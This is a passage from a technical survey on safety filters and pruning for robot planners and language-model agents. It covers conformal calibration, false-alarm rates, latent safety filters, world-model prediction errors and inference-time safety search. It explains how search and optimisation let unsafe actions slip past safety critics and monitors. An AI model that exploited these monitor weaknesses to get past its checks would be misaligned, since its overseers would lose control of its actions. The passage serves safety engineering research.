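The number of hazards limits how strict the guarantee can be. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the smallest miss rate that can be guaranteed with $n$ hazards as 1/($n$ + 1), so a limit of 5% needs at least 19 hazards and a limit of 1% needs 99. With fewer, false alarms are unavoidable. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, proved that a rule based only on the ranking of $n$ hazards has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − ($n$ + 1)δ, where δ is the limit on the miss rate. With nine hazards and a limit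 of 5%, such a rule rejects at least half of all safe cases.

The conformal guarantee limits the miss rate to 5% on average over all the sets of hazards that the designer might have collected, which is why it is possible with only 30 hazards. Luo and colleagues point out that catching all 30 does not prove a miss rate below 5%, because a critic that misses 5% of hazards would still catch all 30 about 21% of the time. With 99 hazards and the threshold set at the fifth lowest score, about one set in 20 leads to a threshold that misses more than 9%. A designer who wants 95% confidence that one particular threshold misses at most 5% has to use the second lowest score instead.

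### The safe actions a threshold rejects

This procedure does not limit false alarms, so the next step is to score a set of known safe actions and count how many the threshold rejects. In 2021, Luo's team tested the method on recorded driving data, using a system that had to warn of dangerously close vehicles. The system stayed within the permitted miss rate, and false alarms were below 1% in many set-ups.

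More recent results show that the loss can be much greater. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) used a planner that pushes a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze. A block sits at a random position and appears only in the camera image. The filter checks each action, which consists of five pushes, and brakes the ball if it rejects the action. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches the block or a wall, either during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

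The filters in this comparison read different *latents*, the compressed representations that networks make of an image. One read the planner's own latent, and another read a latent from a separate network that had learned only from safety labels. The table shows the share of safe actions that each filter rejected.

| Permitted miss rate | Planner's latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% |
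| 1% | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| 5% | 19.5% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.4% |

At a permitted miss rate of 5%, the better filter still rejects about one safe action in nine. If its errors were independent, a safe 20-step plan would pass the filter 9% of the time. The main cause of these false alarms here is that safe and unsafe actions get similar scores, though overestimates of danger can add to them.

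A low average miss rate can also hide a high miss rate for one kind of hazard. At a limit of 2%, the filter on the planner's latent missed 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of those that the block caused. The latent had discarded information about the block, and wall hazards were common enough to keep the average low. One remedy is a separate threshold for each kind of hazard, if the system can identify the kind. Each kind then needs its own set of recorded hazards, with at least 49 for a limit of 2%.

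Mootz and colleagues then ran the planner with each filter set to the same permitted miss rate of 2%. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all runs ended in contact with a wall or the block. With the filter on the planner's latent, contacts fell to 4%, but the planner reached only 39% of the goals. With the filter on the safety latent, contacts fell to 7% and the planner still reached 72% of the goals.

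*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proves a related result for systems that subtract a penalty instead of rejecting actions. Overseers score each action, and the penalty is λ times the difference between those scores and the scores of a safe baseline action. If no action's value exceeds the baseline's by more than $B$, and every harmful action's scores differ from the baseline's by at least κ, then λ = $B$/κ is enough to prevent harm. With $B$ = 10, doubling the margin κ from 2 to 4 halves the required λ from 5 to 2.5. Better separation between safe and unsafe actions therefore reduces the caution required, which fits the results for the two latents.

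### How search weakens the guarantee

The hazards in the maze experiment came from random actions, and so did the limit on misses. Mootz and colleagues leave planner-proposed actions to future work. The difference matters because a planner chooses the most rewarding action that passes the filter, rather than a random one.

Suppose a search tree contains 100 unsafe shortcuts worth 80 each and 900 safe routes worth 50 each. The critic accepts every safe route and misses 5% of the shortcuts, so about five shortcuts survive, making up 0.6% of the remaining branches. If the planning model leaves out the danger, the planner takes one of these shortcuts because they have higher estimated values than any safe route. If the critic's errors are also independent, at least one shortcut survives with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, so the critic gives almost no protection even though it catches 95%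 of the shortcuts.

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes the general effect, in which optimization amplifies a model's errors because it searches over many candidates and prefers those with the most favourable predictions. The effect is weaker when the critic's errors are correlated. If the critic scores all 100 shortcuts the same, it either misses or catches all of them, and the planner takes one only 5% of the time. In real cases, the rate falls between 5% and 99.4%.

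Rechecking the surviving branches with the same critic helps little. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which studies programs that pick the best of several candidate answers, notes that if one judge accepts a wrong answer, the same judge will often accept it again, and other judges often will too. A stricter threshold does help, but it requires more data and rejects more safe actions. To keep the chance that any shortcut survives below 5% without assuming independence, the miss rate per branch has to be 0.05%, and enforcing that takes 1,999 recorded hazards. In the maze, even a looser limit of 0.2% made the filters reject 28% to 67% of safe actions.

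A more direct remedy is to calibrate on hazards that the planner itself would choose. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that a conformal threshold is valid only for the policy that produced the calibration data. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) therefore recalibrates on new data after each policy change and adds a safety margin that grows with the size of the next change. In a search tree, the threshold is part of the policy because moving it changes which branches survive. The designer therefore has to repeat the calibration until the threshold stops changing, then test it on fresh data.

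If new hazards are hard to collect, the designer can reweight the recorded ones. Suppose narrow gaps account for 2% of the recorded hazards but 40% of those the planner chooses, because they are shortcuts. If the critic misses half of the gap hazards and 4% of the rest, its miss rate is 4.9% on the records and 22.4% on the planner's choices. Weighting each recorded gap hazard by 20 and each of the others by 0.61 gives the 22.4% rate from the old data.

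*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) uses weights of this kind and warns that errors in estimating them weaken the guarantee. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) avoids estimating them by limiting how far the new policy may depart from the one that produced the data. That limit suits gradual policy changes better than a planner that searches for the branch that looks best. Searches in which a language model proposes the actions have the same problem.

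The states in the tree may also differ from the training data. In the racing-car experiments of Mao and colleagues, the safety evaluator missed 0.42% of unsafe cases on ordinary images, but 52.78% on predicted images that differed strongly from the training data. (The paper calls a miss a "false positive".) Adapting the network to each new image reduced the latter rate to 7.07%, still about 17 times the ordinary rate. A designer should therefore measure error rates on the states that the search visits, with extra attention to the branches it ranks highest.

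### Testing the planner

Most of the necessary tests use the training simulator. A tester records the trees the planner builds, samples actions from them, and runs those actions to see what happens.

| Test | What to measure | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by depth | Miss and false-alarm rates at each level of the tree | Rates that rise with depth |
| Pruning | Share of actions pruned at each node | Heavy pruning far from any danger |
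| Empty nodes | How often no action passes, at the root and further down | Frequent use of the fallback |
| Reward | Reward with and without pruning, for equal time per decision | A loss larger than safety requires |
| Audit | Share of pruned branches that turn out to be safe | Many safe branches, especially rewarding ones |

When outcomes are random, measuring the critic's errors at each depth requires repeated runs, because one good outcome doesn't show that an action is safe. With 100 runs, a true risk of 10% usually gives an estimate between about 4% and 16%, so a tester cannot always distinguish it from a permitted risk of 5%. After the sampled action, each run should follow the planner's own policy.

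Some of the unpruned planner's reward comes from unsafe behaviour, so the pruned planner should also be compared with one that has perfect knowledge of the danger. This comparison shows how much of the lost reward was avoidable. Mootz and colleagues built such a reference using a filter that reads the block's position from the simulator. The planner reached 74% of the goals with this filter and 72% with the safety latent, a difference of only two percentage points.

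Zhong and colleagues report several of these measures for simulated robot-arm tasks. Their system uses a learned model to rank 16 candidate actions and a set of fixed rules to reject the dangerous ones. It completed 62% of the tasks and had collisions in 3% of the runs, compared with 54% and 18% for the original policy. The rejection rate was 14% and the fallback rate was 8%, so the low collision rate was not due to the system refusing to move. Choosing the best candidate with hindsight would have completed 74% of the tasks. The collision rate alone would have been misleading, because picking a random candidate among those that passed the rules led to collisions in only 7% of runs but completed just 31% of the tasks.

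The tester audits pruned branches to find false alarms, which the planner cannot detect on its own. Suppose a planner pruned 10,000 branches during a test and kept 40,000 safe ones. The tester runs 200 of the pruned branches, chosen at random, and finds that 30 are safe. This means about 15% of the pruned branches were safe, with a margin of about 5 points, so the planner discarded roughly 1,500 safe branches. The false-alarm rate is therefore 1,500 out of 41,500 safe branches, or about 3.6%.

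A rate of 3.6% may be harmless if the lost branches led only to poor plans. The tester should therefore take a second sample from the pruned branches with the highest predicted reward, and another from those near the root, where a false alarm removes the most plans.

### How many episodes a rare failure needs

A test with no failures is weaker evidence of safety than it can seem. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the episodes are independent, the chance of no failures in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, which is about $3/n$. The table also includes tests with one failure.

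| Episodes | Failures | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.1% |

C-MCTS had no violations in 100 episodes of Safe Gridworld, but its true failure rate could still be near 3%. ConstrainedZero failed once in 100 runs of the LightDark task, which matches its 1% target, but its true rate could be almost five times as high. Showing that the rate is below 1% would have taken about 300 episodes without a failure.

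Some papers report smaller upper limits on the failure rate from the same data. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses ($k$ + 1)/($N$ + 1) for $k$ failures in $N$ runs, which gives about 1% for 100 runs without a failure. This is a conformal guarantee, which holds on average, so it does not give 95% confidence that the filter being tested fails less than 1% of the time.

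Comparisons between planners need even more data. On the aircraft task, ConstrainedZero failed in none of 100 runs and the version with a fixed threshold failed in three. Two equally safe planners would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The difference on LightDark, one failure against 66, is too large to attribute to chance. Zhong and colleagues measured a collision rate of 3% over 600 episodes, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. They acknowledge that their three-point gain in success rate over ranking without the safety rules could still be due to chance.

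These figures assume that the designer fixed the threshold before the test. A planner with a true failure rate of 1% has a 37% chance of completing 100 episodes without a failure. If a designer tries ten thresholds that are all this risky and tests each on a separate set of 100 episodes, at least one will almost certainly show no failures. A threshold chosen this way needs a new test. The episodes should also start from varied situations, because 300 runs from the same position mostly repeat one experiment.

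### A checklist for reported results

- **Threshold:** Does it limit a probability, a discounted score or an expected cost, and over how many steps?
- **Data:** Did the designer fix the threshold before the final test, and test it on data that played no part in training or calibration?
- **Source of the hazards:** Do they come from the planner's own choices or from random actions?
- **Errors:** Does the paper give misses and false alarms at the same threshold, for each kind of hazard, and define both terms?
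- **Usefulness:** How often did no action pass, and how much reward did the planner lose compared with perfect pruning?
- **Pruned branches:** Did anyone run a sample of them?
- **Sample size:** How many independent episodes were there, and what is the highest failure rate they leave plausible?

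## Pruning in planners that predict the future from camera images

Most of these tests need a training simulator, but engineers can't build an accurate one for every task. For a robot arm that picks up an open bag of sweets, they would need equations for the soft bag, the loose sweets and the gripper's contact with both. Engineers can instead learn a *world model* from recorded camera images and actions. An encoder compresses each image into a latent, and a second network predicts the next latent from the current one and an action. A planner can then try out actions by running the second network, without moving the robot.

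In these planners, both the predicted future and the critic's estimate of its danger can be wrong. The errors are linked because the critic usually learns inside the same world model that makes the predictions, so it learns its mistakes too. In C-MCTS, by contrast, the critic could correct the planning model because it had learned in a more accurate simulator.

Research on these critics has so far focused on action filters. The systems described below all check the robot's next action rather than prune a search tree.

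### The reachability target

These critics usually learn a *reachability* value instead of an expected cost. Training starts from a *failure margin* $l(z)$, a learned function that is positive for the latents of safe images and negative for images that show a failure, such as sweets on the table. People only have to label the images. The value of a latent $z$ is then

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\,l(z),\ \max_{a}V(z')\Big\},$$

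where $z'$ is the latent that the world model predicts after action $a$. The maximum selects the safest action, and the minimum keeps the worst margin along the way. $V(z)$ is therefore the lowest margin the robot will reach if it behaves as safely as possible from now on. If it is negative, the robot can no longer avoid failure. High values are safe, which is the reverse of a cost critic.

Suppose the bag can be level, tipping or spilled, with margins of 1, 0.5 and −1. Holding still keeps a level bag level, and a sharp pull tips it. Once the bag is tipping, every action leads to a spill, and a spill is permanent.

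- Spilled: $V=\min\{-1,-1\}=-1$.
- Tipping: $V=\min\{0.5,-1\}=-1$. No sweets have fallen yet, but nothing can stop them.
- Level: the best action is to hold still, so $V=1$.

A filter would allow the robot to hold still and reject the sharp pull.

The equation alone does not settle the value of the level state. Because holding still leads back to the same state, any number from −1 to 1 satisfies it. Engineers therefore add a discount factor, which leaves only one solution:

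$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,l(z)+\gamma\min\Big\{\,l(z),\ \max_{a}V(z')\Big\}.$$

With γ = 0.98, the level bag has a value of 1 and the tipping bag −0.97. As with expected cost, discounting limits how early the value can signal a spill. If a spill were unavoidable but the bag kept a margin of 0.5 for $k$ steps before it, the value would be $0.5-1.5\gamma^k$, which is negative only when the spill is at most 54 steps away.

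A critic of expected cost can rate even holding still as dangerous if it was trained on a policy that often pulls sharply. The reachability value is 1 even then, because a careful robot could keep holding still. Using this value removes one of the main causes of false alarms, but it assumes that the robot will switch to the safest behaviour in time. The filters therefore come with a learned *safety policy*, which picks the action with the highest value and takes over when the filter rejects an action.

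The value is also not a probability, so it suits a hard limit better than a limit on average cost. When outcomes are random, the usual version averages the value over the possible next states, so the filter can miss a rare disaster. If a pull had a 10% chance of a spill and otherwise left the bag level, the average would be 0.8 and the filter would allow it.

### The first latent safety filters

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained the value and the safety policy by reinforcement learning inside a world model. They first tested the method on a simulated car for which they could compute the correct answer. The safety policy, using camera images and the car's heading, avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting points where escape was possible. A version given the car's true position avoided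 it from 246.

They then removed all right turns from the training data, and the filter marked a state as unsafe if only a right turn could have saved the car. A reachability critic therefore depends on which actions the data-collecting policy tried, but not on how carelessly that policy behaved.

In a harder simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. In one recorded failure, the value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the margin turned negative only at step 28, when they had fallen. Nakamura and colleagues compared the filter with an SQRL critic trained in the same world model, over 50 runs each.

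| Filter | Lifted safely | Red block fell | Not lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Reachability | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The filters differed in safety by only one to four runs. They differed much more clearly in usefulness, since the stricter SQRL filter was about as safe but stopped the arm from finishing most of its tasks. This comparison does not show the advantage over a critic trained on careless behaviour, because this version of SQRL learned from a policy that tried to minimise risk.

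A real robot arm had to pick up an open bag of sweets. The training data were 1,000 runs of random movements, 150 careful pick-ups and 150 pick-ups that spilled. When the task policy had learned an unsafe grasp, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by about 64%, with 15 runs tested per condition.

### Constraints given as images

These filters each learn a single fixed constraint, but a robot that sweeps a table may have to keep one corner clear today and another tomorrow. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the constraint with an image of the outcome to avoid. The filter encodes the image and measures its similarity to the current latent. If the threshold is 0.8, every latent with a similarity of at least 0.8 counts as a failure. During training, any recorded image can serve as the constraint, so the critic learns a value for each combination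 of situation and constraint.

The world model's latents work poorly for this comparison because two images can be similar in ways unrelated to the danger. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained a small extra network, the *projector*, on labelled distances between positions. On the simulated car, the filter missed 8.2% of unsafe states with the projector and 48% without it. A filter trained for a single fixed constraint missed 4.1%, so the flexibility made the filter somewhat less accurate.

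The user can also choose how much distance to keep. Agrawal and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration on pairs of images that people would call similar. The car's closest approach averaged 0.38 metres when "similar" meant within 0.3 metres, and 0.57 metres when it meant within 0.5 metres. Changing the distance requires no retraining, which would be convenient in a planner. However, the calibration covers only the similarity measure, not errors that the learned value can add.

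On a real robot arm, AnySafe handled a constraint between two regions, while three fixed filters all failed to detect it. AnySafe has been shown to work only for constraints that resemble images in its training data.

### Smoother values and a walking robot

A filter that switches between two policies can keep the robot safe but prevent it from finishing its task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy, LatentCBF, which adjusts the task policy's action instead of replacing it. LatentCBF samples thousands of candidate actions, discards those that fail a safety test and takes the remaining one closest to the original. Of these methods, it is the most similar to pruning, although it evaluates only one step.

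An action $a$ passes if

$$Q(z,a)-\epsilon\ \ge\ \alpha\,\big(Q(z,a_{\text{safe}})-\epsilon\big),$$

where $Q$ is the reachability value of taking an action, $a_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety policy's action, and ε is a small allowance for errors. With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.9, if the safest action scores 0.55, another action needs at least 0.50. The test therefore starts to restrict the robot well before failure becomes unavoidable.

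This only works if the critic scores a safer action above a riskier one while both are still safe. A margin trained on yes-or-no labels jumps at the boundary of failure and is nearly flat elsewhere, so most actions score about the same until failure is close. LatentCBF adds a training penalty that keeps the margin's slope moderate. In a simulated test, this reduced the margin's largest jump between two steps from 1.2 to 0.17 on average. The critic also trains on equal numbers of runs from the safety policy and a task policy, because the filter must evaluate the kinds of actions a task policy proposes.

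On the real bag task, the unfiltered policy spilled in 62% of 60 runs and succeeded in the rest. A switching filter prevented every spill, but the arm stalled in 62% of runs. LatentCBF also prevented every spill and succeeded in 80% of runs. Without the smoother margin, it succeeded in 38%, the same as the switching filter.

In the November 2026 master's thesis *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, Li applied a switching filter to a walking Unitree G1 robot. The filter checks each forward-speed, sideways-speed and turning command and leaves control of the joints to the robot's own walking controller. Li trained the critic in a simulator and compared a camera with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

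The camera was the weaker sensor. In simulation, collisions fell from 49% of runs without a filter to 30% with the camera, 20% with LiDAR and 18% with both. The real robot had to walk around a bin in ten layouts, and with the camera filter it collided in eight. After further training on 157 recordings from the real robot, it still collided in five with the camera filter and in one with the combined filter. With only ten runs, one collision is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 39%. Using a world model to predict the next state before the check changed these results only slightly.

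### When one latent covers safe and unsafe situations

A world model's encoder learns to keep information that helps predict the next latent, which may not include the hazard. Mootz and colleagues ran a maze experiment in which the planner's latent had lost information about the block that the ball had to avoid. In November 2026, they introduced a measure of how many false alarms a filter must raise when it relies on a given latent.

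They sort the recorded transitions into *cells* of similar latents and similar actions. Suppose a cell holds 40 safe transitions and 10 hazardous ones. A filter that makes one decision per cell must accept or refuse all 50, so to accept no hazards it must also refuse the 40 safe transitions. If the other cells hold 60 safe transitions and no hazards, the filter refuses 40 of the 100 safe transitions.

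Mootz and colleagues call this share the *overlap*. With $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazards in cell $j$, it is

$$D_0=\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge 1}a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

No such filter can do better, because to accept no recorded hazard it must reject every cell that contains one, along with all the safe transitions in that cell. A filter that rejects only those cells rejects exactly the share $D_0$.

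The overlap depends on the size of the cells, because a single hazard rules out everything else in its cell. It can also understate how well a trained classifier performs, because the classifier takes the exact latent as input and can separate transitions within a cell. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing latents than for predicting a filter's false-alarm rate.

Mootz and colleagues tested filters on the planner's latent and on the latent of a separate safety encoder, as well as a third design that trained the world model on the safety labels as an extra objective. They also built 600 pairs of scenes in which only the block's position differed, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. All the filters in the table have a permitted miss rate of 2%.

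| Use of the safety labels | Overlap | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the planner's latent | 96–97% | 0% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Extra objective for the world model | 94–96% | 10% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 86% | 16.1% | 72% |

A better classifier would not have made the planner's latent usable, because the two scenes in each pair had almost identical latents. Adding the labels to the world model's training changed little, although Mootz and colleagues trained this version only once, with a single weight on the labels. The separate encoder was clearly better, but all of this evidence comes from one maze.

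Designers can instead adapt the encoder to the safety task. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that adjusting a pre-trained image encoder while training the critic made the filter much better at avoiding collisions. But their world model no longer worked with the adjusted encoder, because it had learned to predict the original encoder's latents. A separate safety encoder avoids this conflict by letting the planner keep its own latent.

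### When the world model predicts wrongly

A world model can also predict an escape from danger that is impossible in reality. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on recordings in which a simulated car never entered a particular danger zone. When they had the model predict a path into the zone, the car jumped to a safe place in the next predicted image. A critic trained on such predictions learns to rate driving into the zone as safe.

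Their method, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. Several networks predict the next latent, each with its own estimate of the random noise. The uncertainty $u$ measures how far their predictions differ beyond that noise. The failure margin then becomes

$$\min\{\,l(z),\ \kappa(\varepsilon-u)\,\},$$

where ε is the highest uncertainty the filter tolerates and κ is a scaling constant. With κ = 1 and ε = 0.5, a state with a margin of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.8 gets −0.3 and counts as a failure. Because the reachability value looks ahead, the robot also avoids states from which every path leads into unfamiliar territory. C-MCTS does the opposite and keeps actions on which its ensemble disagrees.

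Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal calibration on familiar runs, and the critic's error rates were very sensitive to its value. In a test with the simulated car, the critic missed 5% of unsafe states at the calibrated value and had a false alarm rate of 7%. Raising ε by 0.3 increased the missed unsafe states to 57%, while lowering it by 0.3 increased the false alarm rate to 15%.

They also tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to pull out the middle block of a stack, with 1,000 starting positions.

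| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Known failures and disagreement beyond noise (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Using the ensemble's simple variance gave slightly fewer failures, but the arm often did not finish its task. Separating missing knowledge from ordinary noise avoided most of this drop in completed tasks. UNISafe still overrode 38% of the actions, compared with 7% for the filter that accounted only for known failures.

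Networks can also make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) sent a simulated car across a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. UNISafe's networks had all learned the normal speed, so their disagreement stayed low until the car crashed. ACoFi, Huriot and colleagues' filter, also failed to react in time, because it checks the critic against values from the same faulty critic.

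Cao and Bansal's method, published in September 2026, compares the predictions with what the camera then shows:

1. After each real step, it encodes the new image and measures the distance between this latent and the predicted one.
2. It uses adaptive conformal inference to turn the errors so far into a radius, which grows when predictions are poor. A limit set on held-out runs keeps the radius from growing too large, and the robot starts at this limit.
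3. It predicts the next latent for the proposed action and searches within the radius for the latent with the lowest safety value.
4. It allows the action only if this lowest value is above the threshold.

Suppose the predicted latent has a value of 0.5, and this value falls by 0.3 per unit of distance in the worst direction. With a radius of 0.4, the lowest value is 0.38, which is above the threshold of 0.15, so the action is allowed. With a radius of 1.5, the lowest value is 0.05, so the safety policy takes over. On the slippery patch, the measured error rose immediately, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

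They then tested four filters in 480 runs on a real arm, which used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The arm replayed recorded commands, half of which had led to a miss. When the camera images reached the world model ten frames late, the new method rescued twice as many failing runs as the best of the other filters. When the recorded command jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe also rescued many runs, because the movement was unfamiliar. The two approaches catch different errors because UNISafe can reject an unfamiliar action before the robot tries it, while the new method's correction works only after some errors have been observed.

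Tests that replay commands cannot measure whether a robot would finish its task after an intervention. In simulation, where a task policy controlled the robot, the correction left more runs unfinished when Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model. UNISafe had the fewest failures in those tests but often stalled.

The correction comes with a weak guarantee, which covers prediction errors rather than accidents. With the settings used on the real arm, in at least 75% of runs, the fraction of steps where the error exceeds the radius is at most 0.45 plus 17 divided by the number of steps. For a run of 100 steps, this allows the error to exceed the radius at 62 of them.

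The correction also cannot repair a latent that omits the hazard. If the encoder leaves the block out of both the predicted and the observed latent, the two can match perfectly while the ball heads for a collision.

### Moving the check inside the search

In the maze experiment, the filter checked actions only after the planner had chosen them. If the filter rejected one, the ball braked and the planner started again, but nothing kept it from proposing the same action. Even with a filter that was given the block's true position, 22% of the runs with a reachable goal ended with the ball neither at the goal nor touching anything. A planner that pruned rejected actions during its search could look for another route, but Mootz and colleagues did not test this.

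Pruning could save a lot of time here because large world models are slow. In Nakamura and colleagues' LatentCBF experiments, checking 10 actions by predicting the next latent for each took 41 milliseconds. Scoring 7,600 actions directly from the current latent took 10 milliseconds, about 3,000 times less per action. A tree search could therefore score every action at a node and run the world model only for those that pass.

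The better safety checks are harder to use inside the search tree. A separate safety encoder needs a camera image, and a predicted state has none, so the encoder can check only the actions at the root. To use it deeper in the tree, engineers would have to train a second model to predict the safety latent. Cao and Bansal's correction measures the error of one-step predictions. Errors can build up over several steps, so the correction's radius would have to grow with depth. The correction also adds about 21 milliseconds to each check. That is acceptable when a robot that acts 15 times a second checks one action at a time, but checking 1,000 nodes one after another would take about 21 seconds longer.

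## Pruning the actions of language-model agents

A language-model agent can also search over several possible next steps, but its states and actions differ from a robot's. The state is a text history of the user's request, the agent's earlier actions, and the web pages, images or tool outputs that followed. An action may be a tool call, a click or the next piece of a written answer.

The danger score can come from two kinds of model. A *trained critic*, like the safety critics described so far, is a network fitted to labelled outcomes. A *prompted judge* is a general-purpose language model that receives the history, an action and an instruction to rate how safe the action is. The judge needs no recorded violations, so a designer can use it at once and change its rules by editing the instruction. But its scores aren't fitted to outcomes, so they may be poorly calibrated.

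A wrong score does more harm when the agent can't undo the step. A program can discard a draft answer before anyone reads it, and a simulator can restore an earlier state, but a website may offer no way to cancel an order.

### Choosing among drafts of an answer

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats writing an answer as a constrained decision problem. Each *token* (a word or part of a word) is an action, and harmful text adds to a cost. After each token, the paper's method, InferenceGuard, subtracts the cost from the remaining budget and divides the result by the discount factor, as Threshold UCT does. But InferenceGuard's budget applies to each answer rather than to an average, so a harmless answer cannot make up for a harmful one.

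The score comes from a trained critic, a small network that takes the language model's internal activations and the remaining budget as input. One output predicts whether the finished answer will stay within the budget, and the other predicts its quality. Ji and colleagues trained it on five sampled answers for each training prompt. The search then works as follows:

1. The language model writes several short continuations of the answer so far.
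2. The critic scores each one. A continuation gets a large penalty if its predicted chance of staying within the budget is 0.5 or less.
3. The program keeps the best few and extends them in the same way.
4. Once an answer is complete, the program replaces the prediction with the answer's measured cost.
5. If no continuation is safe, the program samples again and bans the tokens that the failed continuations had at the same positions.

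A threshold of 0.5 is reasonable here because step 4 can still catch a miss before the user receives the answer. The same threshold would be too risky for a robot, because an action with a 49% predicted risk would pass.

Ji and colleagues prove that an optimal policy stays within the budget with probability 1, provided that its expected cost, including the penalty for unsafe answers, is finite. This guarantee does not cover the practical search, which is not optimal. In tests, every answer stayed within the budget with Beaver-7B, a language model already trained for safety, and 91% did with Alpaca-7B, which had no such training. A learned cost model measured the harm in these tests, so the result for Beaver-7B means only that no answer exceeded the budget according to the cost model's scores.

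Searching over text can also be inefficient. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several search methods on harmful requests. In each test, the language model had to continue an answer that already began with ten tokens of a harmful reply. Llama Guard 3 1B, a separate model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, scored the candidates. The simplest method, *best-of-N*, generates several complete answers and keeps the one scored safest. With equal computing power, it produced fewer harmful answers than beam search or MCTS.

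Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the number of scoring calls. If a search compares four candidates for each of 32 tokens, a single answer takes 128 calls, while best-of-N scores each answer once. Their system uses a critic that scores every possible next token in one call, which would reduce the 128 calls to 32. They trained the critic on four million Llama Guard scores to predict the score Llama Guard would give right after the next token, so it predicts less far ahead than a critic of future cost.

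The table gives the share of harmful answers on two sets of requests, with the same computing budget for every search method.

| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| MCTS | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

SAFFRON-1 needed roughly a third of the computation of best-of-N to reduce the share of harmful answers on HEx-PHI, the harder set, to about 40%, which is still substantial. Pruning therefore saves computation for language models only if the scores take little computation to produce.

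SAFFRON-1 also excludes every token that never appeared in the critic's training data, because the critic's scores for such tokens are arbitrary. This is the opposite of the C-MCTS rule, and it can cause false alarms. Qiu and colleagues give non-English tokens as an example of unseen ones, so the rule could block a harmless answer in another language. Both test sets consist of harmful requests, so the table doesn't measure how often false alarms occur.

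### A prompted judge in simulated households

*SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that carries out household tasks in a simulator. The agent receives images and instructions and picks actions such as opening a cabinet or turning on a tap. One baseline is a one-step lookahead, for which the paper cites C-MCTS as a model. At each step, the agent proposes two actions. The program saves the simulator's state, tries the first action, scores the result from 0 to 1 for safety, restores the state and does the same with the second. The agent then takes the action with the higher score.

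The paper calls the score a "learned safety value", but Qwen3-VL, the same language model that runs the agent, is simply prompted to assign it from an image of the result and a list of hazards. The model is not trained on violations.

The paper's main method, SafeBranch, trains the agent itself. When a run breaks one of the simulator's safety rules, GPT-4o identifies the step responsible and writes a short piece of advice. The program returns the simulator to that step, and the agent uses the advice to propose a safer action. The program then deletes the advice and stores the unsafe and safe actions as a pair. Training on 475 such pairs makes the agent more likely to choose the safe action in the same situation, so it needs no critic or judge while it works.

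The table compares the methods on 32 household tasks. The last two columns come from larger sets of tasks, in which Lee and colleagues added an unrelated object to the scene or replaced the target object with an unfamiliar one. In the self-check, Qwen3-VL reviews each action before the agent carries it out.

| Method | Completed | Completed safely | Safely, object added | Safely, new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
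| Untrained agent | 66% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Self-check | 61% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| One-step lookahead | 22% | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| Trained on repaired branches | 59% | 28% | 36% | 47% |
| GPT-4o critic at run time | 66% | 41% | 52% | 62% |

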